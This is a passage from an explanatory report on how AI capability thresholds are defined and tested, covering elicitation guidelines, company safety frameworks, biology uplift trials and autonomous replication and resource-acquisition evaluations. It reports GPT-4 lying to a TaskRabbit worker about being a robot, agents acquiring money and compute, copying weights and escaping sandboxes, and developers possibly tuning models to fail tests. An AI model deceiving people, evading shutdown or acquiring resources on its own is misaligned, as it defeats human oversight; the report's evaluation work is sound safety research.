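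They use affordances to separate three kinds of capability. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it could do now, with the affordances it has. Its reachable capabilities are its contextual capabilities plus whatever it could do with affordances it could eventually obtain.

A chatbot on a disk in cold storage has the absolute capability to chat, but it has neither the contextual nor the reachable capability until someone loads it. If a model can't add six-digit numbers on its own but can open a web page with a calculator on it, six-digit addition is a reachable capability but not a contextual one.

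With a bare command line, the invented model has the contextual capability to solve 3 tasks. If it also had an internet connection, it might be able to download or write a scaffold and restart itself inside it. It could then solve the agent's 9 tasks, even though no person had built the agent.

Sharkey and colleagues hold that giving a system more affordances increases its contextual and reachable capabilities but not its absolute capabilities. During training on a fixed body of text, a model can do nothing except predict that text, but its absolute capabilities may grow a great deal. They therefore recommend that auditors review any decision to expand a system's affordances, and that developers release a system in stages, starting with trusted evaluators who can estimate its absolute capabilities before it reaches the public.

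Absolute capability resembles the unlimited reading but is narrower, because it allows only the system's surroundings to vary. Further training produces a different system, so a weak model doesn't have the absolute capability to do whatever someone could one day train it to do.

The scheme is ambiguous about scaffolds, though. Sharkey and colleagues count scaffolding prompts, standing instructions, and any database from which the system retrieves text as part of the system. They also list scaffolding among the things that determine a system's affordances. If the scaffold is part of the system, moving from the command line to the agent increased the model's absolute capabilities, but if it is an affordance, the move increased only the contextual ones. A regulator who wrote "absolute capability" into a rule would first have to decide which classification applies.

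"Eventually" also sets no time limit. A system with a little money and unlimited time might obtain many things, so the definition of reachable capability needs a limit on time or cost.

### What a little more work would fix

METR's 2024 guidelines set the limit by effort, aiming to estimate what a model could do after a plausible amount of later enhancement. METR has several reasons for not testing the model only as it is. Someone may modify it because the developer has published the weights, a thief has taken them, or an employee has access. Even if the weights are secure, a popular model has many users trying many approaches, and it is hard to put an upper limit on what clever prompting will achieve. An outside evaluator may also suspect that the developer has adjusted the model to fail these particular tasks while keeping most of the underlying skills. Such cheating is less likely to succeed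 when the evaluator actively tries to improve the model's performance.

Testers can't do all of that enhancement themselves. METR's solution is to do some basic work first, including at least some fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools, and then sort the remaining failures by how easily someone could fix them.

A failure is "spurious" if it has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. For example, the scaffold may have cut off the instructions, or the model may have refused on ethical grounds or done half the work and suggested that somebody else finish. Testers correct spurious failures even in the final test. They can fix the fault and run the task again, fix it and continue from that point, or count the run as a success.

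"Real" failures have no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea or loses track of something from much earlier in the task. Testers try to reduce these failures on the development tasks but leave them uncorrected in the final test. METR also recognises trade-offs, where a fix for one task may worsen performance on another. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to check less will cause mistakes elsewhere. Testers may treat a trade-off as spurious, or try to reduce the failures on the development tasks and accept any that remain.

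METR judges whether a failure of disposition is spurious by asking whether an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct it, and whether the same mistake recurs in the same direction.

Whether a failure is classed as spurious can decide whether a model reaches the threshold. Suppose that on one of its 11 failed tasks, the invented agent found the weakness in the practice computer but wrote instructions for a human to follow instead of exploiting it. METR lists this behavior as spurious, so the testers may count the run as a success. The score then rises from 9 to 10 and the model reaches the threshold, although no one has run it again. The 10 is an estimate of what the model would do under slightly better conditions, so it is a claim under the bounded reading.

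METR calls its recommendations informed guesses, and it had not confirmed by experiment that the types of failure are distinct or behave as expected. METR adds in *Resources*, a page introducing the guidelines, that testers may still underestimate a model if an easily fixable limitation never shows up as a specific failure they can correct.

METR hopes that a small, experienced team could do the elicitation within a month, and it designed its wider evaluation protocol for a budget of a few million dollars. A hostile government with the weights could spend far more than that, so the sorting of failures and any added safety margin have to cover the difference between what the testers did and what the government could do.

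### A property of the model or of the conditions?

One could object that all this makes a capability depend on too much besides the model. A threshold has to apply early, when the developer may not know what products it will build, who its customers will be or which tools they will connect. Weights can also be stolen or published, and nobody can then recall every copy. Safeguards that suited a chat product would then have been designed for the wrong conditions. It seems safer to ask what the model itself can do and apply the answer in every setting.

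Company policy already reflects some of this. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, requires safeguards for a model at the highest capability level ("Critical") even during development, whatever the plans for release. In *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes a test with a similar aim, called a "bottleneck assessment". Testers pick a skill, such as laboratory technique, whose absence stops most people from causing the harm, and check whether the model supplies it. If it doesn't, the developer can argue that the obstacle would remain even if the model were widely shared.

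A more recent proposal goes further towards measuring the model alone. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company wants to set common thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. For a text of $N$ tokens,

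$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing evenly among eight tokens.

Measuring perplexity requires only the weights and a sample of text, with no scaffold, tools or attempts at a task. All four set-ups of the invented model have the same weights, so they would have the same perplexity on a fixed text. Supporters would see this as a great advantage, because a developer can't lower the result by testing with a poor scaffold. But the set-ups scored 0, 3, 9 and 14, and nobody can work out from perplexity which of those scores to prepare for. The choice of text is also a condition, since a model may predict novels well and computer code badly. OpenAI isn't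 offering perplexity as a test of hacking skill. It wants the first threshold to concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model, and it would use other evaluations alongside perplexity.

One reason to define capabilities conditionally is that every test has conditions, even a plain chat, but further training provides a stronger reason. Someone could turn a small chatbot into a leading model by enlarging its network and continuing to train it with a leading laboratory's data and computing power. If the definition allows unlimited training, the small chatbot "can" therefore do everything the leading model can, and a threshold meant to identify dangerous models would include every model. A definition that allows no training would miss what someone who stole a model's weights could do with a weekend of training. A sensible definition has to fall between these extremes, so it needs a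 limit on the cost of training.

These positions are closer than they look. Instead of asking whether a model has a capability, one can ask for the lowest cost at which somebody could get it:

$$C^*(M) = \min\{\text{cost}(E) : M \text{ achieves } X \text{ on } D \text{ at rate } r \text{ using } E\},$$

with access, help and safeguards held fixed. This is a fact about the model, and a developer can estimate it before deciding on any product. A company could require strong protection for the weights if $C^*$ is below what a well-funded thief could spend.

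For the invented model and a threshold of 10 tasks, the tests put an upper bound of \$10,000 on $C^*$. They give no lower bound, because a better scaffold might succeed for less than \$100 even though the \$100 agent failed. $C^*$ also falls whenever somebody invents a better method, so an estimate needs a date. People still disagree about how large a cost to allow, and the answer depends on who or what would cause the harm.

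### Attackers and models acting alone

For misuse, the attacker's means set the limits. If the threat is a criminal group with one good programmer and \$20,000, testers should use scaffolds that such a programmer could find or write, and spend about \$20,000 running them. The invented model solves 14 tasks under these limits and crosses its threshold. $H$ covers whatever the programmer can contribute during the attack. $G$ depends on whether the group uses the public product or has the weights.

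The limits are different for autonomous harm, where the model causes damage without anyone directing it. The relevant means are those the model already has or can arrange for itself, roughly what Sharkey and colleagues call its reachable capabilities. Nobody writes it a better prompt or pays for ten attempts. If the invented model answers customers' questions on a shopping site and has no command line or way of getting one, its score under these limits is 0.

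The limits aren't always tighter, though. For ordinary coding work inside the company, a developer may give its model an excellent scaffold, a very large inference budget and access to other machines. The model might even be able to start a training run. Few criminals have as many resources. So an autonomy test starts from the planned deployment that gives the model the most resources, including the developer's own internal use.

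A model acting on its own may still have human help, since it may be able to hire or deceive people. OpenAI's definition of "long-range autonomy" refers to a long series of actions that no human directs, including tricking people where the plan requires it. OpenAI's description of a model that survives, copies itself and acquires resources also covers mixed cases, because it applies whether the model is following someone's instructions or acting on its own initiative. If a person starts the process, that person's money and skill count at the beginning, and the model's own resources count afterwards.

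OpenAI uses the same division, between malicious users and a model acting by itself, when it chooses safeguards. To show that malicious users can't cause harm, a developer might argue that the model refuses harmful requests and resists jailbreaks, that monitors would catch the users in time, or that only trusted people have access. Refusals do little against a model acting by itself, because nobody is asking it for anything. For that case, a developer might argue that the model can't carry out the task alone, that human and AI overseers would stop it, or that it lacks the permissions and output channels to do harm.

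The difference affects METR's treatment of spurious failures. Suppose a model stops halfway through a task and waits for a person's approval. An attacker can fix this with one sentence in the prompt, so a misuse test should count it as fixable. A model acting alone might wait for ever. METR wrote its guidelines mainly for autonomous capabilities and still corrects this failure. This seems right for a threshold that has to hold for months, because METR's concern includes people who modify the model, and a developer may train the habit out in the next update because customers find it annoying. The correction does seem too generous if the question is what today's model would do unaided.

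### What the companies have written down

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, evaluations should approximate what "the adversary contemplated by our threat model could extract" from the model OpenAI is about to deploy. Testers use the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best scaffolds available. They should adapt this setup to the access OpenAI expects people to have, for example by fine-tuning the model if OpenAI plans to release the weights.

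The table sets this beside METR's approach.

| Part of the claim | OpenAI's framework | METR's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Whose effort counts | The adversary in the threat model | People who might modify or prompt the model later |
| Tools and scaffold | The best scaffolds now available | The best available, with at least a command line and reasoning in steps |
| Fine-tuning | If people will have that access, as when OpenAI releases the weights | At least basic tuning, in every case |
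| Refusals | Almost none | Corrected as spurious failures |
| Cost | No figure | About a month's work for a small team |

OpenAI's most important omission is the level of resources to assume. "The best scaffolds" could mean one run or ten thousand, and an adversary could be a lone amateur or a state. Theft is another gap, because OpenAI's example of when to fine-tune is a planned release, and a thief gets the same access without one. A tester would have to notice that the threat model includes theft to know that fine-tuning was necessary. METR avoids this problem by requiring some fine-tuning in every case.

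OpenAI already treats capability as partly dependent on how a model is deployed. A model that has passed its assessment needs a new one if the company significantly changes the conditions of deployment, such as by allowing customers to fine-tune it, releasing the weights or adding major features. OpenAI also regards the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use, because scaffolds and methods keep improving.

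The capability thresholds specify some of the conditions. One of the two ways to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity is for a "tool-augmented model" to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human intervention. This specifies the outcome, the tasks and the absence of human help, but not a success rate or a budget.

The judgement on Astra, a model that OpenAI assessed in 2026, has the same gaps. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical capability. By 1 September it had gathered more evidence, and it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model meets the threshold. "With the right tools and access", OpenAI wrote, Astra can find previously unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This claim is conditional, but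 a reader can't tell from it which tools are the right ones, what they cost to run or how often the model succeeds.

OpenAI may soon replace the 2025 wording. Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

Other companies' frameworks share part of this structure. The Frontier Model Forum describes those of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI together. In each, the developer specifies capabilities that would create intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, so the definition of the capability assumes an unprotected model. The Forum's example also includes an actor, people with basic technical backgrounds who want to create and deploy weapons. It doesn't specify how much effort they would make, and common testing methods imply different answers. A "threat simulation"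 can be an uplift trial with novices, whose skill and patience then limit the result. A "relative" assessment compares a new model's scores with those of an older one that the developer judged safe, which involves no actor.

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind use a motivated bad actor as their standard, which is close to OpenAI's adversary. Like OpenAI, they don't give a figure for the actor's budget.

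*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The median was 17% for "risk analysis and evaluation", the part that covers risk tolerances and thresholds. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion in that part would still have scored only 39%, the lowest such figure for any of the four parts.

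Stelling and colleagues found that thresholds often use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, and that companies reserve discretion with phrases like "as appropriate". They acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. They scored what companies promise in the documents, which may differ from what the companies do. For example, a company might elicit its models far more thoroughly than its framework requires.

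These documents now have legal weight. A company can show that it complies with the European Union's AI Act by signing the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's public summary for that purpose and also serves as its framework under California law. In it, OpenAI repeats that one round of elicitation gives a lower bound, and says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. But the passage on deciding whether a risk is acceptable mentions progress in scaffolds and elicitation only in general terms. It omits the adversary, the version that almost never refuses and the best available scaffolds, all of which appear in OpenAI's voluntary policy.

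California can fine a large developer up to \$1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. If a company promised to spend at least \$100,000 on elicitation, with fine-tuning, a breach would be clear. A breach would be much harder to show if the company had promised to match what an unnamed adversary with an unstated budget could extract.

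## What does it mean to be able to help make a hazardous substance?

Chemical and biological thresholds mostly concern what a person could do with a model's help, so the person becomes the subject of the claim. Harding and Sharadin give such claims their own form:

> User $U$ is able to $\varphi$ using model $M$.

Harding and Sharadin give the example of malware. A model may be unable to create it, but inexperienced programmers may be able to create it using the model. The opposite can also happen, when a model can describe every step of a procedure but its user can't follow them. Harding and Sharadin leave the analysis of this form to another paper.

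Being able to make a substance using a model doesn't mean that the model helped. A chemist who already knows how to make a compound is able to make it using a chatbot, even if the chatbot tells her nothing new. If the model helped, she would have done worse without it, so the claim needs a baseline for how well she does alone. But people also speak of a model's ability to "help" when no user is involved, as when it does well on an exam.

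### Four claims about help

Saying that a model "can help make a hazardous substance" may mean that it can answer experts' questions, produce a plan that experts judge usable, raise a person's chance of success, or carry out the whole process itself, and each of these claims needs a different test.

| Claim | Test | What a pass leaves open | What a fail leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers expert questions | Question sets, marked against experts' scores | Whether a novice would know what to ask, or could use the answer | Whether the model helps in ways the questions miss |
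| Produces a usable plan | Experts grade plans made with the model | Whether the plan works and anyone could carry it out | Whether someone could repair the plan |
| Raises a person's chance of success | A randomised trial of practical work | Whether other people, or people with more time, would gain as much | Whether the trial was too small or too short |
| Carries out the whole chain | The model runs automated equipment on a harmless substitute | Whether it would manage outside a prepared laboratory | Whether a person could supply the missing step |

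Models do very well on test questions. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 (the safety document published with the model), Anthropic reports that the model scored 0.56 on a set of virology questions, against an average of 0.221 for experts. But *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that experts write such questions in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask next or notice that an answer is wrong. Harding and Sharadin would say that the test lacks "ecological validity" for novices, because it doesn't resemble the way a novice would use the model.

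*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports Luca Righetti's conclusion that a model that fails a dangerous-capability test is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. Righetti, later a senior author of the study by Hong and colleagues, suggested working backwards from evidence that would convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial with non-experts.

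The claim about failing holds only if the test measures something an attacker needs, and measures it well. On one long design task, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, below Anthropic's threshold of 0.80 for notable capability and below the 0.81 of its predecessor, Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter answers, which often skipped small steps that earn marks, and not to a loss of any relevant ability.

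Tests of plans come closer to real use, but nobody makes anything in them. In one of Anthropic's exercises with Mythos 5, five teams planned a catastrophic scenario. Each team had a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, yet every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic calls this an "uplift trial", but it measured how useful the participants found the model and how good the plans looked. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't check by experiment whether the model's biological designs would work.

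A model that lacks a single skill can fail to complete every step on its own and still be a great help to a person who has that skill.

### The arithmetic of uplift

Let $p_1$ be a person's chance of success with the model and $p_0$ their chance at the baseline. Uplift can be a difference or a ratio:

$$\Delta = p_1 - p_0, \qquad R = \frac{p_1}{p_0}.$$

Suppose a model raises a beginner's chance of success from 1% to 3% and a trained chemist's from 40% to 60%. The ratio is larger for the beginner (3 versus 1.5), but the difference is larger for the chemist (20 percentage points versus 2). If 1,000 people of each kind tried, the model would add about 20 successes among the beginners and 200 among the chemists. The difference is therefore the better guide to harm, given an estimate of how many people would try. The ratio is also undefined when $p_0$ is zero, which is a problem for tasks that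 novices almost never complete unaided.

Neither figure belongs to the model alone. Both depend on at least five other things, and a claim about uplift should specify them.

How much a model's help adds depends on **the person's skill**. An expert may not need the help, and a beginner may be unable to use it. In Anthropic's chemistry exercises, Mythos 5 gave more help to users with more expertise. Uplift may therefore be greatest for people with intermediate skill.

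The uplift measured in a trial can depend on the time allowed. Suppose a model cuts a job from ten weeks to five without making it any more likely to succeed in the end. An eight-week trial would show a very large uplift, and a twelve-week trial would show none.

The baseline for comparison could be a library, today's internet or last year's model. If each of five successive models multiplied the chance of success by 1.3, each would look like a modest improvement on the one before, but together they would multiply that chance by about 3.7.

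**The safeguards.** A filter reduces uplift for customers but not for someone who has stolen the weights.

**The model version** can change even within one experiment. During the eight-week trial by Hong and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model, and participants got access to both.

### A randomised trial with novices

Hong and colleagues ran the largest public randomised trial of whether language models help novices in a biology laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus. Half could use the internet but not language models. The others could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers off. Participants received no instructions for the tasks but had unlimited attempts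 within 39 four-hour sessions. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

The preregistered main outcome was completing three core tasks. In the model group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed them, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The model group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower, and the ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

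The result doesn't rule out that the models helped. With so few successes, the data are consistent with a drop of three quarters in the success rate and also with more than a doubling. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but the work was much harder than they expected. They calculate that, at the rate seen in the internet group, a trial of this size had about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

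The researchers also combined all five tasks in a statistical model chosen after the results were in. It estimates that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper end matches that of the main result by coincidence.) The low end would mean that access reduces the chance of success, 1 would mean no effect, and the high end would be a large uplift. Under this statistical model, the probability of some benefit is 85.5%, and an average effect above 2.62 is unlikely.

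The ratio for one task may not hold for a whole project. If a project had three independent steps and a model multiplied the chance of completing each by 1.42, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by about 2.9. But for the three core tasks in the trial, the statistical model gives a ratio of only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

Other results also suggest a modest benefit. On the task with the clearest gain, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, though the model group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 intermediate steps across the tasks, and for 21 of them, more people reached the step in the model group than in the internet group. This matters because someone who gets further in eight weeks might finish if given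 twelve.

Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their high scores on biology benchmarks, so the trial shows that a model can answer questions well and still do little to help a novice succeed. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for one task but often gave wrong details for another. Some of the gap may be due to the users, 40% of whom never gave a model an image. But people who used the models more didn't do better on the one task where the researchers could check this.

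The trial left many conditions untested:

- **The model:** systems released after August 2025, specialised biology systems, scaffolds that link a model to laboratory tools, and products with their safety classifiers on.
- **The user:** trained scientists, teams, and novices with more than the four hours of training in using language models that everyone received.
- **The time and help:** more than eight weeks, study outside the sessions, and advice from other people.
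- **The work:** obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory, and joining the separate tasks into one project.

Some of these would probably raise the success rate, but classifiers and the need to obtain materials would probably lower it. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. No public laboratory trial appears to have tested novices with 2026 models yet. In Anthropic's chemistry exercise with Mythos 5, seven chemists used the model and a control group of only three used the internet alone. All ten worked on paper. Anthropic calls them "non-experts", but they all had PhDs, so its finding of significant uplift can't be applied to undergraduates.

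### Whom the thresholds describe

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known kinds and CB-2 for novel ones. The table compares them with OpenAI's 2025 framework, which the company may have revised since, and with the threshold Google applied to Gemini 2.5.

| Threshold | Who gets help | Compared with what | To do what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Not stated | Make or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
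| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists | Design and deploy a novel weapon |
| OpenAI High | Novices with a basic relevant background | The tools available in 2021 | Create known threats |
| OpenAI Critical | An expert, or nobody | Not stated | Develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or let the model complete the work through connected equipment |
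| Google uplift level 1 | An actor with few resources | Not stated | Cause a mass-casualty event |

None of these specifies a difference or a ratio. The help has to be "significant", "meaningful" or "substantial", and testers could reasonably disagree about whether any of those words applies to a ratio of 1.42.

The choice of baseline affects how much uplift a tester finds. OpenAI's baseline date is before the release of ChatGPT, so under its wording a new model's uplift includes everything that language models have added since then. If no baseline is specified, a tester could compare a new model with an internet that already includes slightly older ones and correctly find little uplift.

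The thresholds also combine the four claims about help differently. CB-1 and OpenAI's High level concern whether a person succeeds, while part of OpenAI's Critical level concerns whether the model can complete the whole chain without a person. CB-2 adds a comparison between the model and a human specialist.

### The 2026 verdicts

Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities as a precaution, because it says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes that threshold. It concluded that Mythos 5 falls short of CB-2, mainly because the model rarely came up with genuinely new approaches and showed poor strategic judgement, for example by carrying out plans in which it had found flaws. Anthropic called this conclusion "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

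The strongest piece of evidence on the other side came from a harmless exercise in which six teams designed a way to protect a crop from an invented disease. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in language models. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were generalists, and two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. Anthropic takes this to suggest that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But with only six teams, generalists would have taken the top two places one time in five if graders had ranked the teams at random. The teams took 16 hours, and graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but no team did it without AI.

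Later verdicts rely partly on this one. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, Anthropic again treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities and finds that it doesn't cross CB-2. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated tests and slightly better on some, but Anthropic had other evidence that Mythos 5 was the stronger model in this field. Anthropic may also skip uplift trials for models that don't advance its frontier, reasoning that the trials are unlikely to change the assessment. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic reports treating Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities too, with the same protections as Opus 5.

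For Mythos 5.1, released in September, Anthropic again reached both conclusions, this time without calling the CB-2 judgement close. Two chemists rated the model's help as highly as that of Mythos 5, comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, and a third rated it zero. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, notes how much the CB-2 finding depends on such labour-intensive human evaluations. It is also unclear which version of the model produced the evidence. Anthropic writes in one place that all the evaluations used the final version, and in another that participants generally used an earlier one without safeguards.

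The CB-2 verdicts also depend on what counts as help. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 can probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". That is uplift in the ordinary sense, but the model doesn't cross the threshold because CB-2 requires it to replace the scarce specialist.

The answer might have been different under an earlier version of CB-2. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the threshold used to concern assistance to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Anthropic describes the new wording as a clarification. But a model could greatly assist such a team without replacing a world-leading specialist, and it would then meet only the old description.

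## What does it mean to be able to acquire resources?

Unlike thresholds for chemical weapons, which mostly concern a person using a model, thresholds for acquiring resources mostly concern a model acting by itself. The worry is that an agent (a model running in a scaffold) could get its own money and computers and keep running where nobody can switch it off.

"Acquiring resources" covers several activities, and a model might be good at some and bad at others. They include earning money through honest work or fraud, getting computing power by renting it or breaking into other people's machines, and opening accounts with banks, email providers and cloud companies (which rent out computers over the internet). The model might also have to keep itself running, which means paying its bills, restarting after a crash and keeping access to its machines.

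Most of the evidence about resource acquisition comes from tests of "autonomous replication", in which an agent also copies itself onto new machines. Replication usually requires resources, but an agent could build up a large bank balance without copying itself.

### ARC Evals and GPT-4

In early 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4, ARC Evals tested the model on something close to the whole task. ARC Evals put GPT-4 in a program that let it run code, reason in steps and delegate work to copies of itself. It investigated whether this agent, running on a rented cloud server and given a small amount of money, could make more money, set up copies of itself and become more robust.

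One of the tasks was a phishing attack, which uses a message to trick someone into giving something away. GPT-4 also hired a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps programs out of websites. When the worker asked if it was a robot, GPT-4 reasoned that it should hide that it was, and claimed to have poor eyesight. The worker then solved the puzzle.

That was a success at one step. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* calls the exercise preliminary, and OpenAI reports that GPT-4 was "ineffective" at replicating, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown in the wild.

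The conditions behind this verdict were unusually clear. ARC Evals had several early versions of GPT-4, but not the one that OpenAI released, and it could not fine-tune any of them. The released version had a longer context (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and solved problems better, and OpenAI acknowledged that both differences were relevant to the earlier versions' limitations. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgment would require ARC Evals to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning. The verdict therefore did not cover the model that the public used.

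Later in 2023, ARC Evals ran a more systematic test. Its researchers thought existing benchmarks were poor measures of danger because they consisted of short, self-contained problems, while the risk depends on what a system does in the real world. They built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude that could use tools to act in the world, write out their reasoning and break a task into smaller ones. They gave these agents 12 open-ended tasks. The agents completed only the easiest, though they made some progress on the harder ones.

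### Testing the parts or the whole

An end-to-end test gives the agent the overall goal and measures how far it gets. It shows whether the agent can get from one step to the next, and it allows for routes the testers didn't think of. But if the agent fails at the first step, say because it can't open an email account, the testers learn nothing about how well it would manage a server. A fully realistic success would also be an instance of the harm, since the agent would then be operating uncontained with its own money.

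The alternative is to test each part separately, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did in 2025 with *RepliBench*. AISI chose the parts by adapting fault tree analysis, which engineers use to work backwards from a failure to the events that would have to combine to cause it. This gave four capabilities, which AISI divides into 20 families of tasks. (AISI gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another.) The table gives an example for each capability and describes how the models of early 2025 did.

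| Capability | Example task | What AISI found |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | Sign up for a cloud account, with simulated email and text-message checks | Good at cloud companies' websites and cryptocurrency payments; some success at persuading simulated people to give money; complete failure at an identity check |
| Obtaining the model's weights | Copy a set of weights to another server despite security measures | Trouble with the more realistic defences |
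| Replicating onto new computers | Deploy copies across a network, each able to do the same again | Weak |
| Persistence | Build a system for controlling a network of machines | Weak, especially at setting up a lasting deployment from scratch |

AISI tested seven models. The best scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 when AISI used only the hardest variants. These are "pass@10" scores, meaning that a task counts as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on only about 6.7% of its attempts at a task has a pass@10 of 50% on that task ($1 - 0.933^{10} \approx 0.5$).

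AISI concludes only that a model that can't do all of these tasks probably can't replicate, given its account of what replication involves. A model that can do all of them may still be unable to replicate.

Even the first half of this depends on having the right list of parts. An agent that lives on cryptocurrency may never need a bank account, so failing a bank's identity check closes off only some of its routes. An agent can also do without its own weights if it copies just its scaffold and pays for access to the model through the developer's ordinary service. (The developer could then close the account, which makes persistence harder.)

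Success on every part doesn't show that an agent can complete the whole chain, partly because testers prepare the start of each task when they test the parts separately. An agent that has to spread copies across a network is given the network. In a real attempt, it would have only the machines it had managed to rent, in whatever state it had left them, and whatever money remained.

The other reason is that failures accumulate. Suppose the chain has four steps and a model succeeds at each 80% of the time. If the steps are independent and any failure ends the attempt, it completes the chain 41% of the time ($0.8^4$). Retrying helps, but each attempt may also attract attention. Let $s$ be the chance that an attempt at a step succeeds and $d$ the chance that it gets the agent shut down, with any other failure leaving the agent free to try again. An agent that keeps trying gets through the step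 with probability

$$\frac{s}{s + d}.$$

With $s = 0.8$ and $d = 0.1$, the chance of success is 89% for one step and 62% for all four. With $s = 0.067$, the per-attempt success rate that gives a pass@10 of 50%, it is 40% for one step and less than 3% for all four. Pass@10 scoring sets $d$ to zero, because the model gets all ten attempts however badly the early ones go, but a bank that receives a forged passport is unlikely to allow more attempts.

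METR took a third approach in its 2024 task suite. The tasks aren't closely tied to any threat model, and they measure something more like the ability to do engineering and research alone at a professional level. This avoids guessing which steps a model would need to take to acquire resources, but good results on the tasks don't show that a model could, for example, get a bank account. METR said it would like tasks with clearer links to the steps of specific threat models.

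### From 5% to 60% in two years

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracks 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models were succeeding more than 60% of the time.

AISI nevertheless thought models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. The tasks are simplified versions of the real actions, and a real attempt would require several actions in sequence without anyone noticing. AISI also says the improvement occurred "only in controlled, simplified environments".

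The average also hides differences between steps. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did well at obtaining computing power and money but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep access to them. These results are fairly reassuring about replication but less so about acquiring resources, which mainly means obtaining computing power and money.

The 60% figure describes models from summer 2025, and models have improved a good deal since. AISI's list of blog posts up to 26 October 2026 includes no newer post on self-replication. The closest in topic is a March 2026 post on SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether an agent can break out of the sealed environment, or sandbox, in which testers run it.

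### The conditions that matter most

Whether the services are simulated or live is probably the most important of the conditions that affect this capability but hardly matter for a set of exam questions. AISI simulated outside services such as payment companies where it could. A simulated cloud company may have no fraud department, which makes the task easier than it would be with a real one. Simulation can also make a model look less capable than it is. AISI found that some models refused to continue after noticing that they were in a simulated environment. The test also does not show whether real people would be more or less generous than the simulated ones.

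An agent's starting money matters because spending it is not the same as acquiring more. A hypothetical agent that starts with \$1,000, earns \$300 a month and pays \$400 a month for computation will run out of money after ten months. If it earned \$500 a month instead, it could run indefinitely and eventually pay for a second copy. After 30 days, it would have \$900 in the first case and \$1,100 in the second, a difference that could easily be luck. A test therefore needs to measure net gain over a period long enough to tell the two cases apart. If the tester pays for the computation and leaves it out of the accounts, the agent will appear to be making money even in the first case.

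A cloud company may take weeks to notice a suspicious customer. If an agent still has its server after a day, that is weak evidence that it could keep the server long term.

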